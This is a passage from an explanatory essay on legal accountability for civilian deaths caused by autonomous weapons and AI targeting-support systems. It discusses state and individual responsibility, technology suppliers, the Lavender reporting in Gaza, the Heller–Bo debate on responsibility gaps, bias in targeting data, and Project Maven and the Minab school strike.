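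| | State responsibility | Individual criminal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches covered | Any breach of IHL, including during development | Only serious violations that are war crimes |
| Whose conduct counts | Everyone whose conduct the law attributes to the state | A person who commits, orders, contributes to or fails to prevent the crime |
| State of mind | No general requirement, though a particular rule may have one | Usually intent or knowledge; recklessness is disputed |
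| Harm | No general requirement, though a particular rule may have one | Depends on how the treaty defines the crime |

Some of a state's obligations apply in peacetime. AP I, for instance, requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. If a state skipped a review that would have revealed the weapon's difficulty with buses, it broke the law before anyone used the weapon. To convict an individual for the same failure, a prosecutor would have to connect it to a particular war crime.

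Attributing conduct to a state is easy when a soldier activates the weapon, because armed forces are part of the state. It is harder when a private company's programmer made the mistake, since selling software to a state does not by itself make the seller's conduct the state's. Victims could instead rely on the state's own conduct, such as failing to test the software or using it near civilians.

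State responsibility also has weaknesses. Bo and her co-authors point out that it may be unclear whether an accidental attack breaches IHL at all, the question on which Jain disagreed with Gaeta and Bo. Even when the breach is clear, the victims may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice, for example, hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

Both kinds of responsibility depend on tracing a violation, by which Bo and colleagues mean discovering it, examining it and attributing it to someone. They say this is difficult because states disagree about what IHL requires of people who use AWS, the weapons can behave unpredictably, and many people share the relevant decisions. The software sets out general target profiles in advance, so even the person who activates a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. The inner workings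 of an AI system may also be hard to examine after an attack. But AWS can keep digital logs, which might give investigators a better record than they have of an ordinary attack.

The report, which the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded, recommends that states work out who must do what, when and where in developing and using an AWS. It also recommends that they share information about how they review weapons, train and advise their forces, and investigate incidents. Third, it recommends concrete limits and requirements. States could identify technical features that make a weapon indiscriminate or make responsibility hard to trace, and could clarify how much knowledge and care they expect from each person involved. This last step would help prosecutors most, because a programmer whom a state has told to test for a particular error can hardly argue that preventing it was someone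 else's job.

In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Boulanin and Bo (2023) argued that states can learn how to regulate AWS from the way international law already assigns responsibility for violations of IHL. The UN talks had mostly been about what people should do with these weapons, with less attention to who would answer for a violation. In the same month, SIPRI published *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Bruun, Bo and Netta Goussac. The report covers what IHL permits, prohibits and requires. States need to settle this before anyone can say whether a particular use of an AWS was a violation.

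### Companies that supply military AI

In a backgrounder that SIPRI published on 26 October 2026, Bruun and Bo discuss the role of companies. States have relied on private suppliers for centuries, for maintenance and training as well as weapons. Bruun and Bo say suppliers of AI are likely to stay more closely involved once fighting has started, because many systems will need constant monitoring and updates, and armed forces that do not fully understand what they have bought will depend on the supplier's advice. They cite reports of AI in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, although they say the number of publicly reported cases is still small. If they are right, more programmers will be working on weapons during the operations in which those weapons are used, and the gap in time that protects them will shrink.

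Closer involvement could also make companies lawful targets. Bruun and Bo give the example of Iran's strikes earlier in 2026 on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which provided a wide range of civilian services. According to the ICRC, IHL protects technology companies and their employees as civilian by default. A company's property loses that protection if a warring party's use of it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers the other side a definite military advantage. A contract with an army would not be enough by itself. A data centre running targeting software during a campaign might well lose its protection, but an attacker would still have to consider the harm to civilians.

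No treaty directly binds private technology companies, according to Opinio Juris' *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (2026). They follow voluntary commitments and non-binding standards, while the states that buy from them have the binding obligations. Those states may be tempted to leave compliance to their suppliers. Many now agree that design decisions, such as the choice of training data, affect whether a military can use a system lawfully. Bruun and Goussac warn in the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Collaboration without over reliance* (2026) that this view could lead a state to put disproportionate trust in its supplier.

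The ICC can try only individuals, so it could not prosecute a company. It could try an executive or engineer for helping to commit a war crime, a kind of liability that Bo set aside in her chapter. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) considers this possibility for providers of AI targeting systems. The Rome Statute makes such a case difficult, because someone who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and most suppliers act for money. Under a separate provision, someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose can be liable if they know that the group intends to commit it. The ICC convicted Katanga on this basis in 2014, partly because he had helped to supply the weapons for an attack on a village. An engineer who kept updating a targeting system after learning that the customer was using it to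 deliberately attack civilians would be at much greater risk under this provision than one who had sold the system without knowing of any such plan.

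## When AI recommends a target and a person approves it

When armed forces use a decision-support system (DSS), a person still makes the formal decision to attack. That person should be the obvious suspect for a prosecutor but could be difficult to convict, as the reporting on an Israeli system called Lavender shows.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* later described the program as ranking everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be a militant. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people and was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender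 wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

Early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or checking why the software had picked someone. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. Two sources said the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted.

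The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in its response to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to verify each target independently.

Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources' claims. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully test such claims without access to the IDF's systems. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that in both accounts, software processes the intelligence first and a person then looks at the result. The accounts conflict over how much that person checks, although it is possible that the directives existed and officers ignored them.

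### What a prosecutor would have to prove

If the source's account is accurate, and an officer spent 20 seconds approving a strike on a man who was a civilian, a court would have no precedent to follow. In the 2025 essay *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo wrote that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AWS or an AI targeting system. Israel has joined neither AP I nor the Rome Statute, but Palestine has joined both, and the ICC opened an investigation there in 2021.

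The act should be the easiest element to establish, because this officer authorised a strike, whereas the operator in the bus case did nothing. A defence lawyer could reply that approving a name is not "launching" or "directing" an attack, because a commander assigned the aircraft and a pilot dropped the bomb. That might rule out treating the officer as the direct perpetrator, but the ICC can also punish people who order or assist a crime. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions as the human role shrinks to supervision. The charge would then be that the officer failed to check the target, which again raises the problems with commission by omission.

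Intent and knowledge are much harder to prove. An officer who honestly believed the man was a militant made a mistake of fact, which excludes the intent the crime requires. Automation bias makes this defence more believable.

A prosecutor could use the reported error rate, because an officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong could hardly claim to have seen no risk. A national court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for the mental element of the crime could find that a 10 per cent chance of killing a civilian was a substantial risk, especially since AP I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.

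An ICC prosecutor might argue that an officer who approved many names knew that at least one person was wrongly marked, but the argument would probably fail. If the quick check caught none of the errors, an officer who approved 50 names in under 17 minutes would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of approving at least one wrongly marked person. That is close to the virtual certainty that counts as knowledge under the Rome Statute. However, a court would consider each strike separately, and for any single name the officer thought the target was very likely a militant.

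The deaths of neighbours and relatives in these strikes raise a different issue. If the army had authorised up to 20 civilian deaths in advance, these deaths were not mistakes. A prosecutor would instead have to show that they were excessive compared with the military advantage of killing one junior militant, and the obvious suspects would be the people who set the limit.

Causation is harder to prove when an officer is charged with failing to check a recommendation, although it looks simple when the officer's approval leads directly to a strike. The prosecutor must show that a proper check would have revealed the mistake. Sometimes a check would not have revealed it, for example if the raw intelligence also pointed to the man the system recommended. Bo adds that with some AI methods, nobody may be able to trace why the system made its recommendation.

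The people who label the data, write the code, set the threshold for a match and approve the strike each control part of the outcome. Bo calls this distributed control. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, imagine a system that flags a shelter for displaced families as a weapons store, and ask whether the responsible person is the programmer, the procurement officer, the operator, the commander or someone higher up.

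As with the Tempe crash, she worries that courts will blame whoever is closest to the harm. She also cites studies of some aviation accidents, which found that responsibility stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the Lavender case, it would be odd to convict the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name while ignoring whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough. But a court can't convict someone by combining what several people knew and did, so at least one of them has to meet all the conditions for liability alone.

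### Heller's case that the gap is nothing new

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen and an adviser on war crimes to the ICC's prosecutor, thinks lawyers worry too much about responsibility gaps. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023), he accepts that an AWS will sometimes kill civilians in a way nobody foresaw and that nobody will be criminally responsible, but he argues that the same is true of human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A bombardier whose bombs drift into a village in an unexpected wind has not committed one either.

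A responsibility gap is therefore an argument against AWS only if AWS would make the gap larger. Heller doubts that they will. He reviews decades of psychological research on how bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort people's decisions, and cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He expects machines to make fewer such mistakes as sensors and software improve, which would reduce the number of deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

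He also thinks that having many people involved can help a prosecutor, who needs only one of them to have known enough to be held responsible. If an AWS killed police officers because it could not tell their uniforms from military ones, the officer who activated it might not have known about the problem, but a programmer who had seen it in tests could be guilty of aiding and abetting. And once a weapon has behaved unpredictably, anyone who keeps using it has been warned that it may do so again.

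In Heller's view, command responsibility does not change the comparison, because it requires a guilty subordinate whatever weapon that person used. The ICTY held in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, that prosecutors need not name the subordinate who committed the crime.

### Bo's reply

Bo agrees that people make bad targeting decisions and that a gap already exists, which she thinks is wider than Heller describes. Her main objection is that he compares the wrong things, because many armed forces plan to combine people and machines. British policy calls this the "default approach". Human assumptions enter the software through its data and target profiles, and the software then influences its users' decisions. Bo borrows an image from the researchers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who expect such combinations to resemble a minotaur, with AI directing human bodies, rather than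 the usual centaur, with a human head directing a powerful machine.

This is a good answer to Heller wherever forces use a DSS, because replacing a tired analyst with Lavender does not remove human error if another tired analyst approves its list. But researchers could still compare a targeting team that uses AI with one that doesn't, if they had the data.

Bo's second objection is that the information needed to judge the AI's accuracy is missing. Armed forces rarely publish how often people misidentify targets, so there is no human error rate to compare with the AI's. States haven't agreed on how many errors are acceptable either, and an accuracy rate from a test may not hold in a new war. She also argues that complying with international humanitarian law requires judging context as well as identifying targets correctly.

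Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, called the lack of benchmarks a legitimate concern, but pointed to psychological studies and to statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither measures how often an intelligence analyst mistakes a civilian for a militant. Without that data, neither Bo nor Heller can show whether AI makes targeting better or worse. This is more awkward for Heller in practice, because he places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, so by his own test a state without good figures should not use it.

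Third, Bo argues that existing impunity for mistakes is not inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst blames the commander for pushing for a low casualty estimate, and the commander blames poor intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide failures in the whole process. Heller takes today's gap as his baseline, and Bo is right that the law could reduce it for all attacks. But that is a reason to reform criminal law in general, and it doesn't refute Heller's narrower claim that a gap of the same size is no reason to ban AWS.

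Bo is less clear about how she would reform the law. She says lawyers must rethink the act, the mental element and causation, and predicts a shift from intent towards knowledge and risk. Prosecutors at the ICC could not rely on that shift to prosecute the officer unless the Rome Statute were amended or the court's judges read it differently.

### Honest mistakes and the responsibility of the state

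Heller and Bo's disagreement is about individuals, but an honest mistake may also matter for the state. Lawyers usually read the ban on attacking civilians as an obligation of result, which means a state must achieve the outcome, not merely try to. Jain departs from that view based on his reading of international practice, and would excuse mistakes that are honest and reasonable.

As his editors, Gaeta and Bo rejected the thesis partly because they read the ban broadly: the rules on attacks exist to give victims of war the greatest possible protection. Applied to the approval of a civilian target, the two positions lead to these results:

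| The officer's mistake | Is the officer guilty of a war crime? | Does the state breach IHL on Jain's view? | Does the state breach IHL on the editors' view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable | No | No | Yes |
| Honest but unreasonable | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

A 20-second check would probably belong in the second row. If so, Israel could not rely on Jain's thesis, even though the officer might still escape conviction.

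### Speed and scale

Heller's comparison also depends on whether he is counting the rate of errors or their total number. Suppose analysts find 10 targets a day and get one wrong, and a DSS then lets the same unit approve 100 a day with five wrong. The error rate has halved, but five times as many people die by mistake.

Bo and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, discussed the speed and scale of targeting in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, an Opinio Juris post published the day after the Lavender investigation. They expanded on the subject in a later article on the joint targeting cycle, the sequence in which armed forces set objectives, develop targets, choose weapons, carry out attacks and assess the results. They argue that a DSS can produce and nominate so many targets so quickly that compliance with IHL may suffer. People still have to verify each target and weigh the expected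 harm to civilians. If the number of targets grows faster than the number of staff, they have less time to review each target and are more likely to defer to the DSS.

Heller answers that automation bias does damage only when the recommendations are wrong. When they are right, he says, the greater danger is "undertrust", when people reject good advice. This is true but doesn't help the officer much, because 20 seconds is too short to tell which recommendations are wrong. The officer also can't learn from a correct identification how many children are in the building.

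An armed force might argue that nobody could feasibly have checked more carefully in the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that defence when the force created the time pressure by choosing a faster system. It cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype whose promoters say it can cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

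### How bias enters a targeting system

A single accuracy rate can hide much worse results for some groups. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, summarise a SIPRI report for which they interviewed experts and held a workshop. They define bias as a systematic and unfair tendency for or against certain people. It can come from data that includes too few or too many people of a certain kind, or from the assumptions of developers and users.

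Biased software may mistake civilians for threats. Someone might program a system to treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy membership, although migrant workers use them too. It might also class a group of men with rifles as fighters when they are hunting or celebrating. The risk is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because the software must infer people's status from their behaviour. Lavender reportedly made such inferences, and Bo notes that frequently changing phone numbers can count towards classing someone as a combatant.

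Software may also miss civilians altogether. For example, a DSS that estimates how many civilians are near a target may not count people in wheelchairs if its training data contained few of them.

These errors affect three rules of IHL. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may attack only military targets, and a biased profile can lead them to strike civilians. They can't judge proportionality properly if the software has left people out of its estimate of civilian harm. The rules on precautions require "constant care" to spare civilians, and Bruun and Bo argue that this includes taking account of differences in age, gender, ethnicity and disability. They are less sure whether IHL's separate ban on discrimination applies to targeting, since the only people it clearly covers are those already in a party's power.

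Bruun and Bo do not think anyone can remove all bias. They recommend more representative data and several layers of verification for DSS, but concede that better data about a local population may require more surveillance of it. They also argue that reducing bias may be a legal obligation. This is hard to reconcile with Bo's earlier chapter on programmers, which assumed that they had no legal duty to check their data. If states turned the obligation into specific duties for developers, her answer about the mislabelled buses would have to change.

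### Project Maven and the Minab school

At the UN exchanges in 2026, Bo applied her concerns about intent and knowledge, automation bias and mistake of fact to Project Maven. The programme began in 2017 by analysing drone footage, but its current platform can also help to identify targets. The Asser Institute says she drew on "earlier analysis" of Maven but does not name it. This may be her 2021 article on mens rea, which she has since cited when discussing how people and machines work together in targeting.

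The institute linked her remarks to the alleged use of Maven in the attack on a school in Minab, Iran. The United States bombed the school in February 2026 and killed nearly 200 adults and children, according to a book review in Inside Story. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, to identify priority targets and help select munitions during the campaign against Iran. Those reports do not establish that Maven recommended the school as a target, or that anyone relied on the system when approving the strike.

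The cause matters because each possibility points to different suspects. The reviewer suggests that the AI may have worked as intended and that the United States accepted a high risk to civilians to hit an important military target. In that case there was no mistake of fact, and the issue would be whether the people who approved the strike knew it would cause excessive harm. The review also mentions reports that American intelligence databases on Iran may have been out of date. An officer who trusted an old entry might have a defence of honest mistake, and a prosecutor would want to know who was responsible for updating the entry and whether anyone had warned that it was old. If Maven itself misidentified the building, the prosecutor would need to know what the officer saw on the screen, how long they looked at it and whether they had reason to doubt it.
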